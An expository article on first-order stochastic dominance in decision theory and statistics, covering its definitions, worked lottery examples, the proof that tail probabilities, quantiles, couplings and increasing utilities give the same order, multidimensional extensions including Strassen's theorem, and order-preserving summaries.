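# First-order stochastic dominance and the summaries that preserve it: mean, median, standard deviation and Gini coefficient

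## When is one uncertain outcome better than another at every threshold?

First-order stochastic dominance ranks uncertain outcomes without assuming how much risk is worth taking. One uncertain outcome dominates another when, for every threshold, it is at least as likely as the other to exceed that threshold. Decision theorists treat dominance as a minimum standard for choice under risk. Statisticians use it to compare populations, and welfare economists use it to compare income distributions.

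First-order stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of uncertain outcomes unranked. People who need to rank every pair therefore tend to reduce each outcome to a single number, such as its mean, its median or some measure of its spread. Some very familiar summaries can fail to agree with dominance even on the pairs it does rank.

### Lotteries and how to describe them

A lottery is an uncertain numerical outcome with known probabilities. The payout of a ticket is one, and so is the income of a random household in a country whose income distribution is known. The letters X and Y stand for lotteries, and larger outcomes are always better. (Where smaller is better, as with debts or waiting times, put a minus sign in front first.)

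Suppose X pays 0 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/4. There are several ways to describe it:

- The **tail probability** at a threshold t is P(X > t), the chance that the outcome exceeds t. Here P(X > 1) = 3/4. At t = 2 the tail probability is only 1/4, since an outcome of 2 does not exceed 2.
- The **distribution function** is F(t) = P(X ≤ t), which is one minus the tail probability. So F(1) = 1/4 and F(2) = 3/4.
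- The **quantile** q(p) is the smallest t with F(t) ≥ p, for p strictly between 0 and 1. Here q(0.2) = 0, q(1/2) = 2 and q(0.9) = 6. The distribution function goes from outcomes to probabilities, and the quantile goes back the other way.
- The **expectation**, or mean, weights each outcome by its probability: 0 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/4 = 2.5.

The quantile q(1/2) is the lower median, which is the smallest median when a lottery has more than one. If a lottery pays 1 or 3 with equal chance, every number from 1 to 3 is a median, and q(1/2) is 1.

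### The definition, and three lotteries

X *first-order stochastically dominates* Y, or *dominates* Y for short, if P(X > t) ≥ P(Y > t) for every number t. It *strictly* dominates Y if also P(X > t) > P(Y > t) for at least one t. Economists often start instead from the equivalent condition that every increasing function of the outcome has at least as high an expectation under X as under Y.

The inequality reverses when dominance is stated in terms of distribution functions. X dominates Y when F for X is at or below F for Y everywhere, so the better lottery has the *lower* curve. Some writers also use "at least x" where the definition above has "more than t". *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) does this, and reserves the word "dominates" for the strict relation. The "at least" and "more than" versions are equivalent. P(X ≥ x) is the limit of P(X > t) as t rises to x from below, and P(X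 > t) is the limit of P(X ≥ x) as x falls to t from above, so an inequality that holds at every threshold in one version also holds at every threshold in the other.

Now take three lotteries:

- A pays 1 for sure.
- B pays 1 or 3 with equal chance.
- C pays 3 for sure.

A tail probability can only change at a payout, so there are just three ranges of thresholds to check.

| Threshold | P(A > t) | P(B > t) | P(C > t) |
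|---|---|---|---|
| t below 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t from 1 up to, but not including, 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| t of 3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers never fall from left to right in any row, so C dominates B, and B dominates A. Both relations are strict because the numbers in the middle row rise at each step. C also strictly dominates A, since inequalities between numbers are transitive at each threshold. B, which ranks in the middle, is the only risky lottery of the three.

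Two lotteries weakly dominate each other only when they have the same tail probability at every threshold, and therefore the same distribution. For example, a bet on heads and an equal bet on tails weakly dominate each other if the coin is fair.

### Many pairs have no ranking

If a lottery D pays 2 for sure, neither D nor B dominates the other. D does better at the threshold 1, because it always exceeds 1 and B does so only half the time. B does better at the threshold 2, because it exceeds 2 half the time and D never does. The two distribution functions cross, so dominance cannot rank this pair and is only a *partial* order.

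B and D are unranked, not tied. If they were equally good, a small bonus on D would make D better. But raising D's sure payment from 2 to 2.10, or even to 2.90, leaves it unranked against B. A sure payment dominates B only if it is at least 3, and B dominates a sure payment only if that payment is 1 or less. Between those amounts, a cautious person can take the sure payment and a person who badly needs 3 can take B, and neither choice conflicts with dominance.

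Almost every pair of normal distributions (bell curves) crosses, so neither dominates the other. A normal lottery with mean μ and standard deviation σ exceeds t with probability Φ((μ − t)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Because Φ rises everywhere, comparing two such lotteries at every threshold amounts to comparing two straight lines in t, with slopes −1/σ₁ and −1/σ₂. Lines with different slopes always cross, so one normal lottery can dominate another only if their standard deviations are exactly equal. Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2014) use this fact in *Partial Stochastic Dominance* to show how fragile the order is. Standard deviations estimated from data will almost never be exactly equal.

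The lines can cross at a threshold that neither lottery is likely to reach. Kamihigashi and Stachurski compare a normal lottery with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. Nearly everyone would take the second. Yet the lines cross at t = 10, and above 10 the first lottery has the higher tail probability. Each lottery has less than one chance in 10²³ of exceeding 10, but the second still does not dominate the first, because dominance must hold at every threshold, however unlikely.

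Their response is a measure of how nearly one lottery dominates another. Y's score against X is one minus the largest amount by which Y's distribution function rises above X's at any point. A score of 1 means full dominance. The score is also the highest possible probability that Y is at least as large as X, across all the ways the two lotteries could depend on each other. For the two normal lotteries above, the score is too close to 1 for a computer to distinguish from 1. For B and D it is 1/2 in either order, which fits the impression that neither nearly dominates the other. The measure is useful for judging near misses, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough.

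### Being at least as good in every state

Dominance is easy to confuse with a stronger relation. Suppose the outcomes of X and Y both depend on the state of the world, such as how a coin lands or what the weather is. X is *statewise* at least as good as Y if X's outcome is at least as high as Y's in every state. This implies dominance, because X exceeds any threshold t in every state where Y does.

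The reverse does not hold, as an example from Tarsney shows. Someone flips a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays \$1 on heads and nothing on tails, and the Tails ticket pays \$2 on tails and nothing on heads. The Tails ticket is not at least as good in every state, because it pays less if the coin lands heads. But it stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, because both tickets have probability 1/2 of paying more than \$0 and only the Tails ticket can pay more than \$1.

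Checking dominance requires only the two distributions, while a statewise comparison also requires knowing which outcomes occur in which states. The philosopher Russell illustrates this in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* with a deck of cards. One gamble wins a scooter if the card drawn is red, and a second wins the scooter if the card is a diamond. The first is at least as good as the second whatever card is drawn. If the second gamble wins on a club instead, its chance of the scooter is still 1/4, so the red gamble still dominates it. But the red gamble is no longer at least as good in every state, because it wins nothing when a club is drawn.

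For numerical outcomes, X first-order stochastically dominates Y exactly when we can rebuild both lotteries on a common set of states, without changing either one's distribution, so that X pays at least as much as Y in every state. In the ticket example, we can make the Heads ticket pay its dollar on tails instead of heads. Its distribution stays the same, and the Tails ticket now pays at least as much as the Heads ticket whichever way the coin lands.

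The definition needs the restriction to numerical outcomes. Russell describes a writer choosing between two coffee shops, who cares about good coffee and a calm room and can't rank one of these above the other. The Percolator offers both with probability 2/3, but 1/3 of the time it is closed and the writer gets neither. Quixote's offers both with probability 1/3, good coffee alone with probability 1/3 and a calm room alone with probability 1/3. If each possible outcome is treated as a threshold, the Percolator is always at least as likely to meet it. It has a higher chance of providing both goods, and the two shops have the same 2/3 chance of providing at least good coffee and the same 2/3 chance of providing at least a calm room. Yet Quixote's is certain to provide at least one of the two goods, so it is plainly the better choice if a wasted day is bad enough. No arrangement of states could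 make the Percolator at least as good in every state. Russell fixes the definition by letting a threshold be a set of outcomes, such as "good coffee or a calm room or both". This change makes no difference when outcomes are numbers on a single scale, so the simpler definition is enough there.

### Being more likely to come out ahead

"X dominates Y" neither implies nor follows from P(X > Y) > 1/2, so it is also a mistake to read it as "X will probably beat Y".

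One option can be likely to beat another without dominating it. Suppose D pays 2 for sure, and a lottery pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. D pays more than the lottery 60% of the time, but it doesn't dominate the lottery because it has no chance of paying more than 2, while the lottery has a 40% chance.

One uncertain outcome can also dominate another and still be likely to pay less. Suppose we roll one die. Y pays the number on the face. X pays one less than the number on the face, except that it pays 7 on a roll of 1. The payouts of X are then 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, each with probability 1/6, and those of Y are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, also with probability 1/6 each. X strictly dominates Y because their tail probabilities are equal at every threshold except those from 6 up to 7, where X's is higher. But Y pays more than X on five of the six possible rolls.

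That example depends on tying both lotteries to the same die. If the two draws are independent, a dominating lottery cannot lose more often than it wins. By symmetry, Y is as likely to beat an independent copy of itself as to lose to it. Now suppose X, which dominates Y, replaces the copy. Whatever value Y takes, X is at least as likely as the copy to exceed it and no more likely to fall short of it. Ties can still make an outright win unlikely. A lottery that pays 3 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise strictly dominates A, but it beats A only one time in ten and ties the other nine.

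"More likely to come out ahead" also has a defect that dominance lacks, because it can rank lotteries in a cycle. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely payouts. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. With independent draws, the first beats the second in 5 of the 9 combinations, the second beats the third in 5 of 9, and the third beats the first in 5 of 9. No single number attached to each lottery could reproduce that pattern, because ordering by size never produces a cycle. Dominance ranks none of these three pairs.

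### Second-order dominance and the convex order

Two further relations take attitudes to risk into account. *Second-order dominance* is a weaker order than first-order dominance, and everyone who prefers more and dislikes risk agrees with its rankings. Lecture notes from MIT define it using utility functions, which measure how much a person values each outcome: X second-order dominates Y if X has at least as high an expected utility for every utility function that is increasing and concave. "Concave" means that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before, so a person with such a function never prefers a lottery to a sure payment of its mean. For example, a sure payment of 2 second-order dominates an even chance of 0 or 3. The gamble has mean 1.5, so anyone who dislikes risk finds it no better than 1.5 for sure, and anyone who prefers more finds 1.5 no better than 2. Neither option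 first-order dominates the other, because the gamble can pay either more or less than 2.

The *convex order* compares lotteries with equal means and ranks them by risk alone. Y is riskier than X in this sense if every concave function, increasing or not, has at least as high an expectation under X as under Y. For example, B and D both have mean 2, but B is riskier because it has the same distribution as D plus a coin flip that adds or subtracts 1. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that three natural definitions of "riskier" give this same order: adding noise that averages zero whatever the original outcome, being worse for everyone who dislikes risk, and moving probability from the centre to the tails while holding the mean fixed. A riskier lottery has at least as large a variance (the mean squared distance from the mean), but of two lotteries with equal means,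 the one with the larger variance need not be riskier in this sense. Like first-order dominance, the convex order is partial.

### From rank tests to economics

According to Levy's (1992) survey, *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, forms of the idea were in use as early as 1932. Oja (2012), in *Descriptive statistics for nonparametric models*, credits the notion of a stochastic ordering to Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...* Mann and Whitney were studying a test that the statistician Frank Wilcoxon had proposed two years earlier. Given a sample of x's and a sample of y's, the test counts the pairs in which the y is smaller than the x. Few such pairs suggest that the x's tend to be smaller. Mann and Whitney proved that the test is consistent whenever the distribution function of x lies above that of y at every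 point, meaning that with enough data it is practically certain to reject the hypothesis of equal distributions. This condition is a strong form of dominance of y over x, since it requires a strict inequality at every threshold instead of at one or more.

Van Dantzig (1951), in *On the consistency and the power of Wilcoxon's two sample test*, showed that the same test is consistent in a much wider class of cases, whenever x is more likely than not to be smaller than y. At sufficiently strict significance levels, it is consistent in no other cases. A rejection therefore points to which variable is usually larger, a weaker claim than dominance. By itself, it is poor evidence that one distribution function lies below the other everywhere, although the title of the 1947 paper invites that reading.

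In *Ordered Families of Distributions*, Lehmann (1955) studied families of distributions with a parameter, such as a dose or a true effect size. Lehmann wanted to make precise the idea that large values of the parameter go with large values of the outcome, and the paper compares several definitions of an ordered family, some from Lehmann's own work of the previous few years. Kamihigashi and Stachurski trace the basic properties of first-order dominance to this paper, and its introduction to economics to *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (Quirk and Saposnik, 1962). They also repeat the economist Border's remark that people have rediscovered the concept "too many times for an exhaustive listing".

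Economists took up stochastic dominance in earnest at the end of the 1960s. In *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, Hadar and Russell (1969) set out first- and second-order dominance as rules for comparing risky prospects when nobody knows the chooser's exact utility function. Rothschild and Stiglitz's paper followed within a year, and Levy dates the wide use of dominance in finance, agriculture and operations research from those two years.

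## Why do tail probabilities, quantiles and increasing functions give the same order?

The definition of dominance compares tail probabilities, but people who work with dominance often compare something else, such as quantiles or expected utilities. When outcomes are numbers the choice makes no difference, because the following four conditions are equivalent for any lotteries X and Y:

- **Tail probabilities:** P(X > t) ≥ P(Y > t) for every number t.
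- **Quantiles:** q_X(p) ≥ q_Y(p) for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Ordered copies:** on some common set of states there are lotteries X′ and Y′, with the same distributions as X and Y, such that X′ ≥ Y′ in every state.
- **Increasing functions:** E[g(X)] ≥ E[g(Y)] for every nondecreasing function g for which both expectations exist.

Here q_X is the quantile function of X, F_X is its distribution function, and E stands for expectation. A nondecreasing function never falls as the outcome rises, though it may stay flat. The shortest proof shows that each condition implies the next and that the last implies the first.

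### The proof

Suppose X has at least as high a tail probability as Y at every threshold. Then F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for every t. For any level p, the quantile q_X(p) is the smallest t at which F_X has reached p. F_Y has also reached p at that t, because it is at least as high as F_X. Since q_Y(p) is the smallest t at which F_Y has reached p, q_Y(p) ≤ q_X(p).

Next, suppose X's quantile is at least as high as Y's at every level. We build the copies by drawing a single random number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting X′ = q_X(U) and Y′ = q_Y(U). Then X′ ≥ Y′ for every value of U.

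It remains to check that X′ has the same distribution as X. For any lottery, q(p) ≤ t exactly when p ≤ F(t). If p ≤ F(t), then t is one of the points at which F has reached p, and q(p) is the smallest of those, so q(p) ≤ t. Conversely, if q(p) ≤ t, then F(t) ≥ F(q(p)) ≥ p, because F never falls. Therefore

P(X′ ≤ t) = P(U ≤ F_X(t)) = F_X(t),

where the last step holds because a uniform number falls below any level between 0 and 1 with probability equal to that level. The same argument works for Y′. Nothing here requires F to be continuous or strictly increasing, so the construction covers lotteries with a few discrete payouts as well as those with smooth densities.

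Probabilists call a pair like X′ and Y′ a *coupling* of the two lotteries. A coupling specifies how the two depend on each other without changing either one's distribution.

Since the copies satisfy X′ ≥ Y′ in every state, any nondecreasing function g gives g(X′) ≥ g(Y′) in every state, and so E[g(X′)] ≥ E[g(Y′)] if both expectations exist. An expectation depends only on the distribution, and the copies have the same distributions as X and Y, so E[g(X)] ≥ E[g(Y)].

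To complete the cycle of implications, suppose E[g(X)] ≥ E[g(Y)] for every nondecreasing function g. For any number t, the step function that equals 1 above t and 0 at or below it is nondecreasing. Its expectations under X and Y are P(X > t) and P(Y > t), so P(X > t) ≥ P(Y > t).

Some lotteries have such heavy tails that certain unbounded functions have no expectation, and the proviso that expectations exist excludes those functions from the comparison. This does not change the order, because the last step of the proof used only step functions, which are bounded and always have an expectation. The order would be the same if g ranged over bounded nondecreasing functions alone.

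In economic terms, g is a utility function, and X dominates Y exactly when everyone who never prefers less to more gets at least as high an expected utility from X as from Y, whatever their attitude to risk.

### The four conditions on A and B

Lottery A pays 1 for sure, and lottery B pays 1 or 3 with equal chance. B dominates A, and each condition can confirm it:

- For thresholds from 1 up to but not including 3, B has tail probability 1/2 and A has 0. They are equal at all other thresholds.
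- A's quantile is 1 at every level. B's is 1 at levels up to and including 1/2, and 3 above that.
- The copy of A pays 1 whatever U is. The copy of B pays 1 if U ≤ 1/2 and 3 otherwise, so it never pays less.
- For any nondecreasing g, E[g(B)] − E[g(A)] = ½g(1) + ½g(3) − g(1) = ½(g(3) − g(1)), which cannot be negative.

The copies also show dominance as an upward movement of probability. All of A's probability is at 1. Moving half of it up to 3 gives B, and moving the other half up as well gives C, which pays 3 for sure.

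A slightly messier pair shows how to read the moves off the construction. Let Y pay 0 with probability 0.25, 2 with probability 0.5 and 6 with probability 0.25. Let X pay 2 with probability 0.4 and 6 with probability 0.6. One uniform number U gives these copies:

| Value of U | Y′ | X′ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| above 0.25, up to 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 0.15 |
| above 0.40, up to 0.75 | 2 | 6 | 0.35 |
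| above 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 0.25 |

Y becomes X when probability 0.25 moves from 0 to 2, probability 0.35 moves from 2 to 6, and the rest stays in place. Y's probability at 2 has to split, with some staying and some moving up.

There is usually more than one way to construct ordered copies. A die with faces 2 to 7 dominates an ordinary die with faces 1 to 6. The uniform-number construction pairs each face with the one above it, so the copies always differ by exactly 1. We could also leave the faces 2 to 6 alone and replace only the 1 with a 7. The copies are still ordered, but they are equal in five cases out of six. No coupling of these two dice, ordered or not, could make them equal more often, because only 5/6 of their probability overlaps. Lindvall (1999), in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, proves that, in general, requiring the copies to be ordered never lowers the highest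 achievable chance that they are equal.

Ordered copies also make other useful facts easy to prove. If X dominates Y and h is nondecreasing, then h(X) dominates h(Y), because h(X′) ≥ h(Y′) in every state. Converting positive payouts from dollars to log-dollars therefore cannot create or destroy a dominance relation. If X₁ dominates Y₁ and X₂ dominates Y₂, then X₁ + X₂ dominates Y₁ + Y₂, provided X₁ is independent of X₂ and Y₁ is independent of Y₂. The proof builds each pair of ordered copies from its own independent uniform number and adds the copies.

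If the variables being added are not independent, their sums may not preserve dominance. Let X₁ be +1 or −1 on a fair coin flip and let X₂ = −X₁, so that their sum is always 0. Let Y₁ have the same distribution as X₁ and let Y₂ = Y₁, so that their sum is +2 or −2. All four variables have the same distribution, so each X weakly dominates its Y. But the sum of the Ys exceeds 0 half the time and the sum of the Xs never does, so X₁ + X₂ does not dominate Y₁ + Y₂.

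### Strictly increasing and smooth utility functions

The step function in the proof is an odd utility function, because someone with that utility would value extra money only if it took them past t. Economists often assume that more is always strictly better, which excludes step functions, so one may ask whether the equivalence still holds without them.

It does, because a strictly increasing function can come as close to a step as we like. Take a bounded strictly increasing function such as h(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which stays between −1 and 1, and add a small multiple εh to the step at t. The sum is strictly increasing. If its expectation is at least as high under X as under Y, then

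P(X > t) − P(Y > t) ≥ −ε(E[h(X)] − E[h(Y)]) ≥ −2ε.

This holds for every positive ε, however small, so the left side cannot be negative.

The sum still jumps at t. If utility functions must also be smooth, use a steep S-shaped curve instead, but put its centre slightly to the right of t. One choice is

gₙ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−n(x − t − 1/√n))).

As n grows, gₙ(x) tends to 1 for every x above t and to 0 for every x at or below t, so its expectation tends to the tail probability. The small shift is needed for lotteries that can pay exactly t. If the curve were centred at t, it would equal 1/2 there for every n. For lottery A, which always pays 1, the expectation of gₙ at the threshold 1 would then be 1/2, although A has no chance of paying more than 1.

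A class of functions that cannot approximate step functions may give a different order. Increasing concave functions cannot approximate a step at t, because a concave function that rises steeply at t must rise at least as steeply everywhere below t. Second-order dominance requires one distribution to have at least as high an expected value as the other only for these functions.

If X strictly dominates Y, the preference for X is strict under every strictly increasing function g with finite expectations under both lotteries, meaning that E[g(X)] > E[g(Y)]. The copies X′ and Y′ differ with positive probability, since otherwise X and Y would have the same distribution. Wherever they differ, g(X′) is higher than g(Y′), and elsewhere the two are equal. If g is only nondecreasing, the expectations may be equal. A constant function, for example, has the same expectation under every lottery.

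### The integration-by-parts version

Economics courses usually reach the same result by calculus. The formula is

E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(t)(F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) dt.

The integral is at least zero because u′ ≥ 0 when u is increasing and F_Y − F_X ≥ 0 when X dominates Y.

The textbook derivation assumes that all outcomes lie between two numbers a and b, that both lotteries have densities, and that u has a continuous derivative. Write f_X for the density of X. Integrating by parts gives

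E[u(X)] = ∫ u(t)f_X(t) dt = u(b)F_X(b) − u(a)F_X(a) − ∫ u′(t)F_X(t) dt.

Since F_X(b) = 1 and F_X(a) = 0, this equals u(b) − ∫ u′(t)F_X(t) dt. Subtract the same expression for Y, and u(b) cancels.

The formula also holds for distributions without densities, such as lotteries A and B. Between 1 and 3, A's distribution function is 1 and B's is 1/2, and elsewhere the two functions are equal. The integral is therefore ½(u(3) − u(1)), which matches the direct calculation above.

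To do without densities, write u(x) as u(a) plus the integral of u′(t) over all t from a up to x. Taking expectations and swapping the order of integration gives

E[u(X)] = u(a) + ∫ u′(t)P(X > t) dt,

with the integral running from a to b. Border (2016), in *Notes on selected topics in decision-making under uncertainty*, takes a similar route for a non-negative lottery and u(x) = x: first integration by parts for a bounded lottery with a differentiable distribution function, then a more general theorem for everything else. The formula for the difference also holds for lotteries that range over the whole number line, as long as both expected utilities are finite.

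For the formula to hold, u must equal the integral of its own derivative. A utility function made of connected straight segments qualifies despite its kinks. A step function does not, because its derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, so the right side of the formula would be zero even when the tail probabilities differ. Even a continuous function can fail. The Cantor function climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but only on a set of points with total length zero. Its derivative is zero everywhere else, so the formula would give no difference in expected utility between 1 for sure and 0 for sure, when the true difference is 1. The proof by ordered copies covers all these functions without special treatment.

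The formula does have one advantage over the copies: it shows how people disagree when neither lottery dominates. Every threshold t gets the weight u′(t), the value of a little more money at that point. Compare B with D, which pays 2 for sure. D has the higher tail probability from 1 to 2, and B has the higher one from 2 to 3, by 1/2 in each case. So

E[u(B)] − E[u(D)] = ½(u(3) − u(2)) − ½(u(2) − u(1)).

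Whether someone prefers B depends only on whether going from 2 to 3 is worth more to them than going from 1 to 2. The same reasoning gives another proof of the converse. If F_X is above F_Y over some range of thresholds, a utility function that rises steeply in that range and very slowly elsewhere gives X the lower expected utility.

### When outcomes are only partially ordered

Many outcomes have more than one dimension. A household, for example, has an income and a state of health, and it may be unclear whether more of one makes up for less of the other. The outcomes then have a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked.

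In more than one dimension, the definition of dominance uses sets instead of thresholds. A set of outcomes is an *upper set* if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains everything at least as good. On the number line, the only upper sets are "more than t" and "at least t" for each t, the empty set and the whole line, so thresholds are enough. With two or more dimensions there are many more upper sets, including some with staircase-shaped boundaries. In general, X dominates Y if P(X ∈ S) ≥ P(Y ∈ S) for every upper set S that has a well-defined probability.

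Thresholds set by single outcomes are too few, as Russell's two coffee shops illustrate. The Percolator (both goods with probability 2/3, otherwise neither) does at least as well at every such threshold as Quixote's (both, coffee alone or calm alone, with probability 1/3 each). But its expected utility exceeds that of Quixote's by

⅓[u(both) + u(neither) − u(coffee) − u(calm)].

This is positive only if adding a calm room is worth more to someone who has good coffee than to someone who doesn't. So the naive definition ranks the Percolator first whatever a person's utilities are, but only people who treat the two goods as complements have a higher expected utility there. Mosler and Scarsini (1991), in *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance*, describe the general version. Comparing the chances of doing at least as well as x in every dimension, for each x, gives the same order as comparing expected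 values for a restricted class of increasing functions, in which gains in different dimensions reinforce one another. Comparing the probabilities of all upper sets gives the same order as comparing expected values for all increasing functions. The two orders agree on the number line but can differ in higher dimensions.

So the tail-probability and increasing-function conditions both generalise, provided upper sets replace thresholds. Ordered copies are harder to construct, because the method using a single uniform number relied on ranking all the outcomes from worst to best, which a partial order doesn't allow. Strassen's *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965) studies when there is a joint distribution with two prescribed individual distributions and some further property. In *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces* (1977), Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien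 use Strassen's result to show that the order defined by the expectations of bounded increasing functions is equivalent to having ordered copies. They wanted this mainly to compare random processes, whose outcomes are whole paths over time.

Most people call the equivalence Strassen's theorem. Lindvall considers the name formally misleading, because Strassen mentions the result only briefly, as one application of a more general theorem, and never writes out the dominance condition. Lindvall's paper gives a direct proof for the usual spaces of probability theory, provided the order is *closed*. This means that if two sequences of outcomes converge, and each outcome in the first is at least as good as its partner in the second, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. Lindvall adds that easy proofs seem to exist only for finite sets and the number line.

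Jukna and Sergeev (2025) give a proof for the finite case in *Strassens theorem*. Let X be the dominating lottery. Match as much of Y's probability as possible to equal amounts of X's probability at outcomes at least as good. Suppose some of Y's probability at an outcome y is left unmatched.

Then all of X's probability on outcomes at least as good as y must already be matched, or we could match more. The same is true of outcomes at least as good as any outcome of Y matched to that probability, because otherwise we could rematch some of Y's probability there and free some of X's probability for y. We repeat this step until it reaches no new outcomes, and let S be the set of all outcomes of X reached.

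S is an upper set. All of X's probability in S is matched, and it is matched to outcomes of Y that the chain has reached. Those outcomes are also in S, since every outcome is at least as good as itself, and they include y, which still has unmatched probability. So Y has more probability in S than X does, which contradicts dominance. The matching must therefore be complete, and a complete matching is exactly a pair of ordered copies.

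A matching is also a list of probability transfers. In *First-order Dominance*, Martin Range and Østerdal (2019) give an example with two attributes, each with levels 1, 2 and 3, giving nine possible outcomes. Eight transfers, which move 0.24 of the probability in total, turn their first distribution into their second. Each transfer goes from a better outcome to a worse one, so the first distribution dominates the second. It does not dominate their third distribution, which gives the best outcome probability 0.18 instead of 0.15, because downward transfers cannot raise the probability of the best outcome.

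Checking every upper set is impractical for larger problems. A grid with n₁ levels of one attribute and n₂ of the other has (n₁ + n₂)!/(n₁! n₂!) upper sets, counting the empty set and the whole grid. The example has 20, and a grid with ten levels of each attribute has 184,756. Searching for transfers is much quicker, and Martin Range and Østerdal found a method for two attributes whose running time grows in proportion to the number of outcomes.

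Some economists use "first-order dominance" for a weaker relation between multidimensional distributions, one that suits attributes that can substitute for each other. When a writer claims that one population dominates another in income and health, it helps to check which relation they mean before relying on the claim.

### Where upper sets fail, and Russell's repair

Upper sets deal correctly with the coffee shops and with another of Russell's counterexamples, in which every pair of outcomes has a ranking but the order is too long to be represented by real numbers. Hell and Heaven each have uncountably many circles. Each circle of Hell has only countably many circles worse than it, and each circle of Heaven has only countably many better than it. One act leads to Hell for certain and another leads to Heaven for certain, and under each act, any countable set of circles has probability zero.

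Both acts are certain to do at least as well as any given circle of Hell, and both have probability 0 of doing at least as well as any given circle of Heaven. By the naive definition, going to Hell therefore weakly dominates going to Heaven. Including the upper set "somewhere in Heaven" in the comparison corrects this, since going to Hell has probability 0 of landing in it and going to Heaven has probability 1.

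But Russell then shows that even upper sets can fail. Suppose someone cares about love and money, and any increase in love, however small, outweighs any amount of money. The amount of love they get is uniformly random between 0 and 1 whatever they do. They can pick up a \$100 bill or leave it on the ground. Picking it up is obviously better.

Yet every upper set has the same probability whether or not the person takes the \$100. An upper set here consists of all outcomes with more than a certain amount of love, x, and possibly one or both of the outcomes with exactly x. Any exact amount of love has probability zero, so the set has probability 1 − x in both cases. By the upper-set definition, leaving the \$100 therefore weakly dominates taking it.

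Ordered copies give the right answer, which is that leaving the money does not dominate taking it. Leaving it means having less money, so for that to be at least as good in every state, it would have to come with strictly more love in every state. Its average amount of love would then be strictly higher. But the average is 1/2 in both cases, so no such copies exist.

Russell's repair is therefore to define dominance by ordered copies. X dominates Y if there are copies of X and Y, with the same distributions as the originals, such that X's copy is at least as good as Y's in every state. This fits the concept's purpose, which was to compare lotteries state by state when only their distributions are known. Russell also gives an equivalent definition without states, which answers the possible objection that a relation between two distributions shouldn't need to mention them. In this version,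 X dominates Y if some joint distribution over pairs of outcomes has the distributions of X and Y as its marginal distributions, in that order, and puts all its probability on pairs whose first member is at least as good as the second.

Russell proves that upper sets and ordered copies agree whenever the lotteries have only countably many possible outcomes, and also in many continuous settings, including the number line. The repair therefore makes a difference only for some orders that countably many sets cannot describe.

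Jaffe and Raban (2025), in *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem Beyond Regular Orders*, show that the two definitions nearly agree for a broad class of orders that need not be closed. If X is at least as likely as Y to fall in every upper set, then for any ε > 0 there are copies of X and Y that are correctly ordered with probability at least 1 − ε, though there may be none that are correctly ordered with probability 1.

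Their simplest example ranks the numbers from 0 to 2 by counting one number as better than another only if it is larger by strictly more than 1. Let Y be uniform between 0 and 1, and X uniform between 1 and 2. For any small ε > 0, each value y of Y below 1 − ε can be paired with y + 1 + ε, and the remaining values of Y with the values of X between 1 and 1 + ε. The copies are then correctly ordered with probability 1 − ε. No pairing can order them correctly with probability 1, because X's copy would then almost always exceed Y's by more than 1, and the means would differ by more than 1, when in fact they differ by exactly 1.

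The choice of definition matters to philosophers who apply dominance to incomplete preferences. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) and Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) both argue for using dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable. In one of Francis and Gustafsson's cases, someone has no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, and an extra dollar would not create one. The first option makes them a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The second swaps the careers and adds a dollar either way.

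Whether the coin lands heads or tails, they don't prefer the second option's outcome to the first's. But swapping heads and tails in the second option leaves its distribution unchanged, and it then gives the same career as the first option plus a dollar, however the coin lands. The two options therefore have ordered copies, so the second dominates the first on Russell's definition too. Francis and Gustafsson's general principle is more vulnerable because it uses single outcomes as thresholds. As worded, it would also require the writer to prefer the Percolator, however bad a wasted day would be.

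## What is an order-preserving summary, and why choose by one?

A *summary* assigns each lottery a number that depends only on the lottery's probability distribution. It is *order-preserving* if X's number is at least as high as Y's whenever X dominates Y, and *strictly* order-preserving if X's number is higher than Y's whenever X strictly dominates Y. The strict version implies the weaker one, because if X dominates Y but not strictly, the two have the same distribution and so get the same number.

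The chance of getting more than 2 is an order-preserving summary, since 2 is one of the thresholds in the definition of dominance. It is not strictly order-preserving, because a sure payment of 2 strictly dominates a sure payment of 1, but neither has any chance of paying more than 2. A rule that assigns 7 to every lottery is also order-preserving, because the weak condition only rules out ranking a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it. Expected utility meets the strict condition if the utility function is strictly increasing and the expectations are finite.

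### Testing a summary by raising outcomes

A summary is order-preserving exactly when raising the outcome in some states, without lowering it in any, never lowers the summary. Checking this is easier than checking the summary against every pair of lotteries at every threshold.

Suppose first that the summary S is order-preserving and X pays at least as much as Y in every state. Then X dominates Y, so S(X) ≥ S(Y).

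For the other direction, suppose that raising outcomes never lowers S, and that X dominates Y. Then X and Y have ordered copies X′ and Y′, with X′ ≥ Y′ in every state. We can get from Y′ to X′ by raising outcomes, so S(X′) ≥ S(Y′). Since S depends only on distributions, S(X) = S(X′) ≥ S(Y′) = S(Y). By the same argument, S is strictly order-preserving exactly when raising outcomes on a set of states with positive probability, and lowering none, always raises S.

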